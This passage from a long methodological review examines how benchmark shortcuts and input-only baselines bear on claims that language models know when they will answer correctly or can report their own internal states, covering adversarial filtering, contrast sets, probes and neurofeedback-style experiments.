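Filtering also cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen items. Dropping the same number of items in a single pass with a single model was less effective and left RoBERTa at 72.1%.

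Newer models soon solved the filtered datasets. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, collected the scores:

| Dataset | Best model at release (%) | People (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 59 | 88 | 86 (2018) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 47 | 96 | 93 (2021) |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 79 | 94 | 90 (2020) |

Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of training on one GPU.

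High scores on a filtered dataset can come from real ability or from cues that the filter missed. HellaSwag has such cues, because Chandak and colleagues' small classifier solved most of it from the endings alone. WinoGrande scores offer some evidence of ability. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% with only a few worked examples, too few to learn a dataset's quirks from. However, some of the items may have been in GPT-4's training data.

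### How many items to drop

The invented quiz shows how filtering can go wrong. Its topic cue gives the right forecast on 750 of the 1,000 questions: 375 geography questions the model answered correctly and 375 music questions it missed.

Suppose a researcher drops all 750 questions that the baseline solves. The remaining questions are 125 geography questions the model got wrong and 125 music questions it got right, so topic now predicts the result perfectly, but in the opposite direction. Forecasting "wrong" for geography and "right" for music scores 100%. A model that forecasts by topic in the usual way scores 0%. That score is only a result of how the researcher chose the questions, though it looks like a remarkable failure of self-knowledge.

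Now suppose the researcher drops 500 of the 750, 250 chosen at random from each topic. That leaves 250 geography and 250 music questions. The model got half of each right, so a question's topic no longer makes a correct answer more or less likely.

So filtering should stop when a classifier retrained on the remaining items does no better than chance, which happens well before the original classifier runs out of items it can solve. AFLite roughly follows this rule if it drops few items per round. At 50 per round, it would need about ten rounds to make the quiz's topic cue useless. By then the retrained classifiers would disagree about which answer the cue predicts, few items would reach a score of 0.75, and the filtering would stop. At 750 per round, it would drop all the items the original classifier can solve in a single round.

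Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), reported in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter test sets and did not limit how many items it could drop per round. In most cases, it dropped more than half of the items in the first round. Some weak models then scored below chance, and one explanation in the paper is that the filter had kept items that go against simple rules of thumb.

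### Objections to filtering

Adversarial filtering lowers a model's ranking most when that model was used to build the filter. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with 18 different models and found that the ranking of the tested models depended on which one had done the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Some of these changes were probably noise. After filtering with the strongest model, every model scored below about 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%, and a few items can change the order of scores that close together. Filtering with one model still makes a dataset harder for others. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with a much older model, RoBERTa's score fell to 78.9%.

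Filtering also removes easy items and keeps mislabeled ones. People's accuracy on SNLI fell by ten points after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may drop genuinely easy examples. Phang and colleagues found that the surviving items disproportionately had labels that the original annotators disagreed about. Some of this concentration is unavoidable. If 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label and a good classifier solves nearly everything else, a filter that keeps 100 items may keep all 20, which raises the error rate from 2% to 20%. Having people recheck the surviving items, as was done for HellaSwag, is a partial remedy.

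A deeper objection is that no filter can remove every cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. They model a writer who starts from unbiased examples but rejects a fraction *r* of those that pair a certain word with a certain label. The word then appears with the other label with probability 1/(2 − *r*), which is 52% when *r* is 8%. In 100 examples containing the word, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split, but in 10,000 it is four standard errors away. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore makes more cues detectable.

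Balancing individual words isn't enough either, as Schwartz and Stanovsky show with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the two-word phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs would still leave longer combinations that predict the label, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn, because a whole text is a combination of words. They add that some of these correlations are worth learning, such as that people are usually happy when they receive a gift.

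Their argument is mainly about training data, and they agree that balancing removes some bad cues. No model has to learn from a test set, so researchers can filter it harder. But a strong enough classifier would solve every item that can be solved from the text, so removing the items it solves would leave only noise.

### Editing items instead of dropping them

Counterfactual pairs avoid some of these problems. Each pair has two similar items with different answers, like Goyal and colleagues' matched pictures, so a cue that both items share can't predict both answers.

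Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extend the idea from pairs to small groups, called contrast sets. Experts take a test item and make several small edits, most of which change the right answer. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, they took a sentence about an astronaut's career "once" she was picked and changed "once" to "before". A model counts as consistent on a group only if it answers every item in it correctly. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Making roughly 1,000 items took one person about a week. No models were used in the editing, so that the items wouldn't reflect one model's weaknesses.

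A poor score on a contrast set shows that a model is relying on something other than the intended skill, but a good score doesn't prove that it has the skill, because the experts can try only a few edits. The edits can also create new cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues calculated that, to avoid this, edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, the edited questions had almost no detectable word cues. In a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

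WinoGrande's twins are also counterfactual pairs, and AFLite broke up many of them by dropping one twin and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. Keeping or dropping both twins together would have preserved the protection the pairs gave.

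### Training on the test set

A more recent approach is to look for shortcuts in the finished test. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on part of the test set and hold out the rest, rotating the held-out part so that every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points. Over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2".

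Merely prompting a model without the images can miss such patterns. Before training, the text-only model scored roughly 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark designed to require vision. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues then wrote filters by hand and removed 54% of VSI-Bench. They compared a video model's scores with and without the video, after training it on similar questions:

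| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered VSI-Bench | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automatic filter in the style of AFLite widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. Shortcuts may remain in the filtered benchmark despite the wider gap. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their test on it, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns in the answers.

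### Filtering a self-knowledge test

On an ordinary benchmark, the full input contains everything needed for the answer, so a perfect filter would leave nothing worth testing. On a self-knowledge test, however, privileged access should still help a model on questions that the best input-only baseline gets wrong.

The 500 balanced questions would distinguish the two ways of scoring 75% on the quiz. A model that forecasts from the topic alone would score 50% on them, while one that is right three times in four within each topic would still score 75%.

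The filter must use only the text. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran AFLite with classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. If those vectors came from the model under test, they might contain the private information that the test is meant to detect, and the filter would then remove the questions that reveal the model's self-knowledge.

Even with the right classifier, the questions left after filtering are unrepresentative. Half of the balanced 500 are exceptions, meaning geography questions the model missed or music questions it got right. Some of these will be lucky guesses or grading mistakes, which self-knowledge could not predict. If 50 of the music successes were lucky guesses, they would make up 5% of the full quiz but 10% of the filtered one.

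A filtered score can also hide weak self-knowledge. Suppose a model has an internal signal that is right 70% of the time, both when the model's answer is right and when it is wrong. Because the model gets most geography questions right, it still has a 56% chance of being right on one when the signal indicates a wrong answer. Its best forecast for every geography question is therefore "right", and similarly, its best forecast for every music question is "wrong". It would score 50% on the filtered set, the same as a model that uses only the topic. Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no would reveal the difference, because its confidence on geography questions should be 88% when the signal is favourable and 56% when it isn't.

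Researchers who filter a self-knowledge test should report the full-set score beside the filtered one. The filtered score depends on which classifier chose the questions, so laboratories that use different filters can't compare their filtered scores directly. The full-set score also measures how useful the model's forecasts are on the original mix of questions. A model that scores 75% on the full set and 50% on the filtered set makes useful forecasts, though anyone who knew its record on each topic could make them too.

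## Predicting one's own correctness from the question alone

Since 2022, researchers have built many systems that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly before it starts writing the answer. The predictions are often good, but it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy comes from information about the model and how much comes from the question.

Most of these systems are probes. A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about its chances of answering correctly, but it doesn't show that the model can report that information. If a probe can't beat an input-only baseline, however, there is little evidence of private information that a self-report could use.

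### P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set the pattern. They defined P(IK), short for "probability that I know", as a model's forecast that it will answer a given question correctly. They trained models to produce it as follows:

1. Ask the model each question 30 times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Use the share of correct answers as the target. If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the target is two thirds.
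3. Add a small output to the model, called a value head, that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into a probability.
4. Train the value head and the rest of the model together to match the targets.

They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head.

A model with 52 billion parameters, trained this way on trivia questions, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on grade-school maths problems and 0.606 on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding Lambada, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the AUROC on Lambada to 0.853.

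Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. Its weakness is that a high AUROC doesn't show what the forecasts are based on. For example, sums with long numbers are harder than sums with short ones, and anyone can see how long the numbers are without knowing anything about the model. Lucky answers can also be mistaken for knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

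"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, as fundamentally about the model itself, because different models know different things. If so, a model's P(IK) should predict that model's correctness better than it predicts another model's. The paper includes an early test of this. Later studies using other methods have found that the advantage is small or absent.

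### SelfAware: one answer key for every model

SelfAware, a dataset from 2023, looks like a test of self-knowledge. It mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and scores a model on telling them apart.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain why SelfAware can't test a model's self-knowledge. The dataset labels a question about mountains "unanswerable" whether a tiny model, a huge model or a person is answering, and regardless of how much they know about mountains. Because the label depends only on the question, private information about the model doesn't help predict it. A good enough input-only classifier could get every item right, and a model that beat a weak one would only have shown that it reads the questions better.

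SelfAware usefully measures whether a model recognises questions that have no definite answer. But a test of self-knowledge has to take its labels from each model's own results, so that the same question can count as known for one model and unknown for another.

### Three shortcuts

Even when the labels come from the model's own results, the questions still contain plenty of cues. Seo and colleagues describe three main ones in the datasets researchers use for this purpose.

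The most obvious cue is the topic, as in the quiz. On ParaRel, a dataset of short factual prompts covering 31 kinds of fact, Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B gets nearly everything right for some kinds and nearly everything wrong for others. If a model usually gets history questions wrong but gets those about Abraham Lincoln right, self-knowledge would show up as confidence on the Lincoln questions.

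The form of a question also helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. On Mintaka, a trivia dataset, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions, 55% of questions asking for a person, place or thing, and 40% of questions asking for a number.

Incomplete answer keys are a less obvious problem. ParaRel includes a prompt about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but gets marked wrong. A classifier trained on such marks learns to predict failure on prompts about someone's field of work. This pattern comes from a defect in the dataset, so better marking would make the classifier's predictions worse.

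### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues devised a way to estimate their combined effect, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE):

1. Have LLaMA-3-8B answer a dataset's questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Give each question to sBERT, a small encoder that turns a sentence into a vector.
3. Train a classifier to predict LLaMA's marks from those vectors.
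4. Test the classifier on new questions. Its score is the AQE.

This is an input-only baseline under another name. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT is too small to know many of the answers itself.

Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 AUROC. Seo and colleagues then trained probes on LLaMA's own hidden states, subtracted the AQE from each probe's score, and treated the difference as the contribution of self-awareness.

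On ParaRel, the probe scored 88.76 (AUROC times 100) and the question-only classifier 82.61, a gap of 6.15. Chance is 50, so the question-only classifier achieved 84% of the probe's lead over chance. On kinds of fact absent from the training data, where neither could rely on a record for each topic, the probe fell to 70.34 and the question-only classifier to 57.55. The gap grew to 12.79, and the question-only classifier achieved only 37% of the probe's lead over chance.

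The conclusion that most of the probe's original score was available from the question alone is sound, although that score would have looked like strong evidence of self-knowledge. The claim that self-awareness contributed 6 points in one test and 13 in the other is much less certain.

### Why the scores don't add up

Subtraction is valid only if the contributions of the question and the model add up to the total, and in general they don't. In the quiz, forecasting by topic scores 75%. If the model also had a private signal that was always right, it would score 100%. Subtraction would credit the signal with 25 points, but the signal alone would score 100%, 50 points above chance. A private signal that was right 70% of the time, like the one in the filtering example, would get no credit.

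A different assumption gives different results. Suppose that the public and private signals are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let *z* be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUROC below it. The squares of these values then add up:

*z*(both)² = *z*(question)² + *z*(private)²

For the original ParaRel test, the probe's AUROC of 0.8876 gives a *z* of 1.214, and the question-only classifier's 0.8261 gives 0.939. The private signal's *z* is the square root of the difference between their squares, √(1.474 − 0.882) = 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78. With topics separated, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.69.

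The last column of this table shows the formula's result for the four datasets on which Seo and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts. Explain is their own dataset of requests to explain something, such as a book or a battle.

| Dataset | Probe | Question only | Gap | Private signal, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 | 78 |
| ParaRel, topics separated | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 | 69 |
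| Mintaka | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 | 73 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions, topics separated | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 | 70 |
| HotpotQA | 80.58 | 70.14 | 10.44 | 75 |
| HotpotQA, no questions that offer a choice of two answers | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 | 73 |
| Explain | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 | 81 |
| Explain, topics separated | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 | 65 |

Seo and colleagues concluded from the gaps that probes rely more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. The gap does grow on three of the four datasets, but the estimate in the last column falls on all four. That estimate also depends on assumptions that are probably false, so it doesn't show that the private signal shrank, only that the direction of the change depends on how the signal is calculated.

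Some of the published gaps also don't match the published scores. The paper gives a gap of 8.54 for the original Mintaka, but its scores give 10.42, so the increase on Mintaka is much smaller than it appears. The paper's gap of 12.21 for the original HotpotQA is also wrong, apparently because it uses a baseline from another dataset. The largest gap in the table, 17.80, nearly disappears when measured by accuracy, with the probe at 76.31% and the question-only classifier at 76.03%. The classifier's accuracy is about five points better than always predicting "wrong", which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of only 55, so at least one of the HotpotQA figures is probably mistaken.

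The probe still beats the question-only classifier in every row, so LLaMA's hidden states contain information that the sBERT vectors lack. That information need not be private to LLaMA, which is hundreds of times larger than sBERT and may extract more from the question, such as how obscure a person is. Ashuach and colleagues used a much stronger encoder, with 8 billion parameters. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had only a small advantage over probes on the encoder's vectors, and in mathematics they had none.

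Seo and colleagues also tried a simpler signal. They told the model to answer in one word and measured how much probability it gave to its top candidates for the first token. On ParaRel with topics separated, this signal scored 73.12, better than the probe's 70.34. They argue that it must mostly reflect the model, because a single number can't carry much information about the question. But it can easily reflect how hard the question is for everyone, so this signal also needs an input-only baseline.

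### Text classifiers against probes

Several studies from 2026 compare probes with classifiers that take the question's words as input. These classifiers usually use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states from just before the model begins its answer. They compared these with TF-IDF and with the length of the question. For mathematics, they averaged AUROCs over three sets of problems:

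| Model | Target | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | single answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | majority of five answers | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | majority of five answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | majority of five answers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

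The probe usually scored clearly higher than the input-only baselines, but in one row question length scored higher than the probe. One of the three problem sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems and counts for a third of each average, so differences of a few points mean little. The margins were smaller on programming problems, where TF-IDF scored as high as 0.86 and the best linear probe scored 0.91.

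Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for competition problems, based on students' results. Their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than those ratings did, which is some evidence that the hidden states reflect what is hard for this model in particular. However, they trained the probes on the model's own results, while the ratings came from people. A fairer baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same results as the probes, with the human ratings as an added input.

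*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scored each probe by its lead over the strongest of four text baselines. The first was TF-IDF, and the second used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third added the topic to those features, and the fourth also added a human guess at the difficulty. On 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B forecast correctness with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the best text baseline and 70.0% for always forecasting "wrong". Among the 153 questions about obscure facts, the text baseline was more accurate than the probe, at 83.0% to 80.5%.

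Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result. Kazei tested it and Qwen3-1.7B on samples from two standard trivia datasets, balanced so that half the answers were right.

| Probe's lead over the best text baseline | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | 20.8 points | 17.7 points |

Refusals account for a small part of the lead, as the last row shows. They were a concern because Llama declines to answer far more often than Qwen and refusals count as wrong, so the probe might only have been detecting an upcoming refusal. Size doesn't explain the lead either, because the lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly.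 The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a stage.

This is probably the best evidence here that hidden states can predict correctness much better than the question text alone. Kazei concedes that the text baselines are probably too weak. A baseline that counts words can't distinguish a celebrity from a minor poet when the name is new to it, though many outside observers could. But Qwen's hidden states gave a much smaller gain on the same kinds of questions, so a general ability to recognise famous names probably doesn't explain all of Llama's lead.

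### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a language model to predict the correctness of many different models. It predicted the other models' correctness as well as its own. It also outperformed both models trained only on their own results and the confidence that much larger models expressed in their own answers. These results are evidence against models having private information about their own correctness, because a predictor built from one model should then work best on that model.

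They conclude that language models have little self-knowledge that helps with predicting correctness. In practice, anyone who wants to know when a model is wrong may indeed do better with a predictor trained on many models' records than by asking the model. But the conclusion about self-knowledge doesn't follow so easily. Like the students in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, a model could lose to an outside predictor and still have private information. The predictor's large amount of data about which questions are hard could outweigh a small private signal.

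Such a signal could explain the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions where two models got different results. The advantage appeared for all three of their main models on all three factual datasets. It was absent from the earliest layers and grew with depth, which would fit looking up a fact in memory.

Their method biases the comparison in favor of the model's own probe. Among questions that only one of two models gets right, any sign in the other model's hidden states that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first model will fail. The outside probe learned to treat it as a sign that the first model will succeed, because the two models mostly succeed and fail together in the full dataset, so its score drops. This can create a gap even if the first model's own probe has no private information to use. But it can happen only if at least one of the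 two models has private information, and the gap appeared for every model, so probably at least one of them has some.

### Judging an answer already given

The evidence so far comes from probes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, instead asked a model directly whether its answers were correct. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer, and then answered again. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

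Spotting errors is a real skill, but it may not be self-knowledge, because an outsider who knew the subject could also reject wrong answers. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers written by another model and presented them as someone else's, Gemma caught them more reliably than its own mistakes, even when the wrong answers were plausible.

As a text control, a classifier used 202 features based on the words and lengths of the question and answer. It predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.564, while a probe on the hidden state just after the answer reached 0.986, so simple word patterns don't explain the verdicts. But the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is right, and it could predict a mistaken verdict just as well.

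The result is weaker when the target is correctness. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, the probe predicted which second attempts would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614. The text classifier scored 0.585 on second-attempt correctness. Kumaran and colleagues describe 0.585 as near chance and 0.614 as a success, though they differ by only 0.03. The probe scored much higher on wrong answers from another model, at 0.81 to 0.86. Those trials include many questions that Gemma could already answer, so question difficulty would be a strong cue there.

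### Two answers to the same question

Question difficulty can't explain why a model gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another, so a within-question comparison controls for it. The researcher collects pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the predictor gives the right one the higher score. An input-only baseline uses only the question, so it gives both answers the same score and gets exactly 50%, counting ties as half.

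A probe that reads only the question would also score 50%, because the model's hidden states are identical until the two answers diverge. To do better, the probe has to read some of what the model writes. Outsiders can see that text too, so the control has to read it as well.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this comparison on Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded cases where the model had already stated an answer by then.

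Across different questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But the length of the puzzle and the number of reasoning steps it required alone reached 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline that combined token confidence with facts about the puzzle scored 0.681. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for that gain ran from just below zero to 0.109, so combining them may not help.

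Within questions, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), so question difficulty doesn't fully explain its performance. A TF-IDF classifier that read the same 48 tokens as plain text reached 75%. The probe had therefore found a real signal specific to each attempt, but that signal was also present in the text.

Kirin found a likely source of the probe's accuracy. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong one came first and in 52% of the rest, so it may mostly have been detecting how soon the model answered.

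The same test gave 53% over 253 pairs on grade-school maths problems and 57% over 102 pairs on a sibling model. Both intervals include chance, but they are wide enough that a modest effect is still possible.

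## Reports of internal states whose labels can be read from the text

To check a model's reports about its hidden states, experimenters have to make the answer key themselves, usually by measuring those states and turning the measurements into labels. In several well-known experiments, the text alone was enough to predict the labels, without access to the model.

### Turning activations into labels

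Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed their method from neurofeedback. In neurofeedback, people watch a live score computed from their own brain activity, such as a fear score while they look at pictures of spiders, and try to change it. The version for language models works like this:

1. Take 1,200 short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. Run 600 of them through the model and use the hidden states to choose a direction.
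2. Run each of the other 600 through the model, and average the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens in the sentence.
3. Measure how far this average points along the chosen direction. Label the sentence 1 if the result is above the median and 0 if it is below.
4. Put a series of labelled sentences in the model's prompt. Tell the model that the labels score the "activation of your brain", but not how.
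5. Add a new sentence and check whether the model considers 1 or 0 the likelier label.

The researchers took one direction from a probe trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. They took the others from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels more accurately as the number of examples grew, and it did best on the morality direction. Its success there is little evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that only judged whether each sentence described something wrong would get most of the labels right.

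The argument for monitoring therefore depends on the results for the principal components. Most had little or no overlap with the morality direction, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that they had no clear meaning. The model still predicted the components' labels fairly well, especially for those that explained the most variation. The researchers concluded that models can monitor some but not most of their activations.

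The step from "unrelated to morality" to "no clear meaning" is weak, because a direction unrelated to morality could still separate sentences about family from sentences about work, or long sentences from short ones. The leading components are the most likely to work this way, since anything that shifts the hidden states a lot is probably a prominent feature of the text. Ji-An and colleagues compared the model with an "ideal observer", a classifier that reads the hidden states directly, and the classifier did much better. But that only confirms that the hidden states contain the labels, which is true by construction. The model needs to be compared with a classifier that gets only the sentences.

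### Shuffled labels and bags of words

Singh and colleagues ran two controls on this experiment, one for each kind of direction.

For the morality direction, they randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The probe still finds a direction, and every new sentence still falls somewhere along it, so a model that could read its own hidden states could in principle predict the new labels perfectly. But the direction no longer corresponds to anything in the text. Llama's accuracy fell from well above chance with the original labels to close to what a model would score by always guessing the more common label. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a Qwen model gave similar results.

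For the principal components, the input-only baseline was a linear classifier trained to predict the labels from the average of each sentence's layer-0 embeddings. Averaging discards word order, so the classifier received only rough information about which words a sentence contained. It matched or beat Llama's own predictions for the first principal component, and results were similar for the other components.

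The drop in performance under the shuffled-label control could have two causes. Shuffling removes the labels' meaning, but it probably also produces a direction that explains little of the variation in the hidden states, because a probe trained on random labels has to rely on small quirks of individual sentences. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do worse on such directions. The failure is evidence against a general ability to read any direction in the hidden states, but they never claimed that models have that ability.

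The layer-0 control doesn't have this problem, since the first principal component explains more variation than any other direction. The comparison was also fair in the amount of data, since the classifier learned from between 100 and 400 labelled sentences and the model saw the same numbers in its prompt. The layer-0 embeddings belong to the model under test, so the classifier isn't entirely independent of it. However, a word's embedding is the same in every sentence, so it can't reveal what the model did with a particular sentence.

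Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to change their activations on request, by writing a new sentence that would earn a given label. Singh and colleagues point out that cues in the text could explain success here too. A model that has noticed that label 1 goes with kind acts can write about a kind act, and its activations will follow. (A harder version fixes the sentence in advance, which rules this strategy out.)

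### Belief dominance

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* to test for a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and update them by monitoring its own thinking.

A "belief" in their experiments is a candidate answer that the model represents while it reasons. Suppose a prompt states that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital of France. The true answer, which the model already knows, competes with the false one in the prompt. Belief dominance measures how strongly each answer figures in the model's hidden states while it works out a reply:

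1. Save the hidden states at many layers for every token of the model's reasoning.
2. Run the model again on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with one saved hidden state in place of "x", and let it continue writing. Repeat this with the hidden state inserted at several different layers.
3. Give the hidden state a score of 1 for Paris if any of these continuations mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise.
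4. Average the scores over all the saved hidden states.

For example, a reply of 100 tokens has 2,000 hidden states across 20 layers. If 800 of them lead the model to mention Paris, the dominance of Paris is 0.4.

The researchers sorted these scores into low, medium and high. They then gave the model 30 labelled questions, ten from each level, and asked it to label a new one. The model was supposed to output only the label, without reasoning through the question first. The hidden states that had determined the label came from an earlier run, so the model was predicting how its reasoning would go. It could have done this by simulating itself, or by noticing which sorts of question had which label.

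On factual questions, Llama 3 70B predicted the level for the true answer with an accuracy of 0.46 and for the false answer with 0.54. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.48 and 0.42. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compared these scores with chance, which they put at 0.33, and concluded that models can often monitor their own beliefs. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored between 0.39 and 0.43, and Llama was not significantly better than chance.

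To see how much of this was available from the text, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 embeddings of only two names from each factual question. One version used the subject and the false answer (such as "France" and "Rome"), and the other used the true answer and the false answer ("Paris" and "Rome"). Neither input included the rest of the prompt, so the classifiers had no information about whether the prompt contained a false claim or who was supposed to have made it.

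| Test questions | Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Original mix | Classifier: subject, false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Original mix | Classifier: true answer, false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Levels equally common | The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
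| Levels equally common | Classifier: subject, false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Levels equally common | Classifier: true answer, false answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were relying on how well known the names are. Models recall facts about famous things more reliably, and fame also affects how readily they give way to a contradicting claim.

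The lower half of the table shows a separate problem. Guessing scores 0.33 only if the three levels are equally common, and they weren't in the original mix of questions. When the levels are made equally common, Llama's best result falls from 0.54 to 0.39. Most of its apparent success at judging the false answer therefore came from the mix of questions, which leaves little self-knowledge to explain.

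### How far the critique goes

The comparison with the classifiers is uneven. They were trained on 450 questions, while the models were given 30, and a linear classifier trained on 30 examples would probably have done much worse. On the other hand, a language model has already learned which names are famous, while a classifier has to learn from its training questions which features of the embeddings matter. The classifiers were also given far less of each prompt. It therefore remains open whether a predictor without access to the model's hidden states could have learned the labels from 30 examples. But the labels are clearly predictable from the names, which is enough to undermine the claim that predicting them requires such access.

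A similar score also does not show that the models used the same cues as the classifiers. The two could reach similar scores by getting different questions right, as in the invented quiz, and only a question-by-question comparison would show whether they did.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reported results don't require privileged access, but they accept that some other version of these tasks might. The controls make it fairly clear that such a version would need a direction that explains much of the variation in the hidden states but that a good classifier can't predict from the words. There may not be many such directions, because the features that most affect a model's hidden states are likely to be features of the input text.

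### Changing the hidden states but not the text

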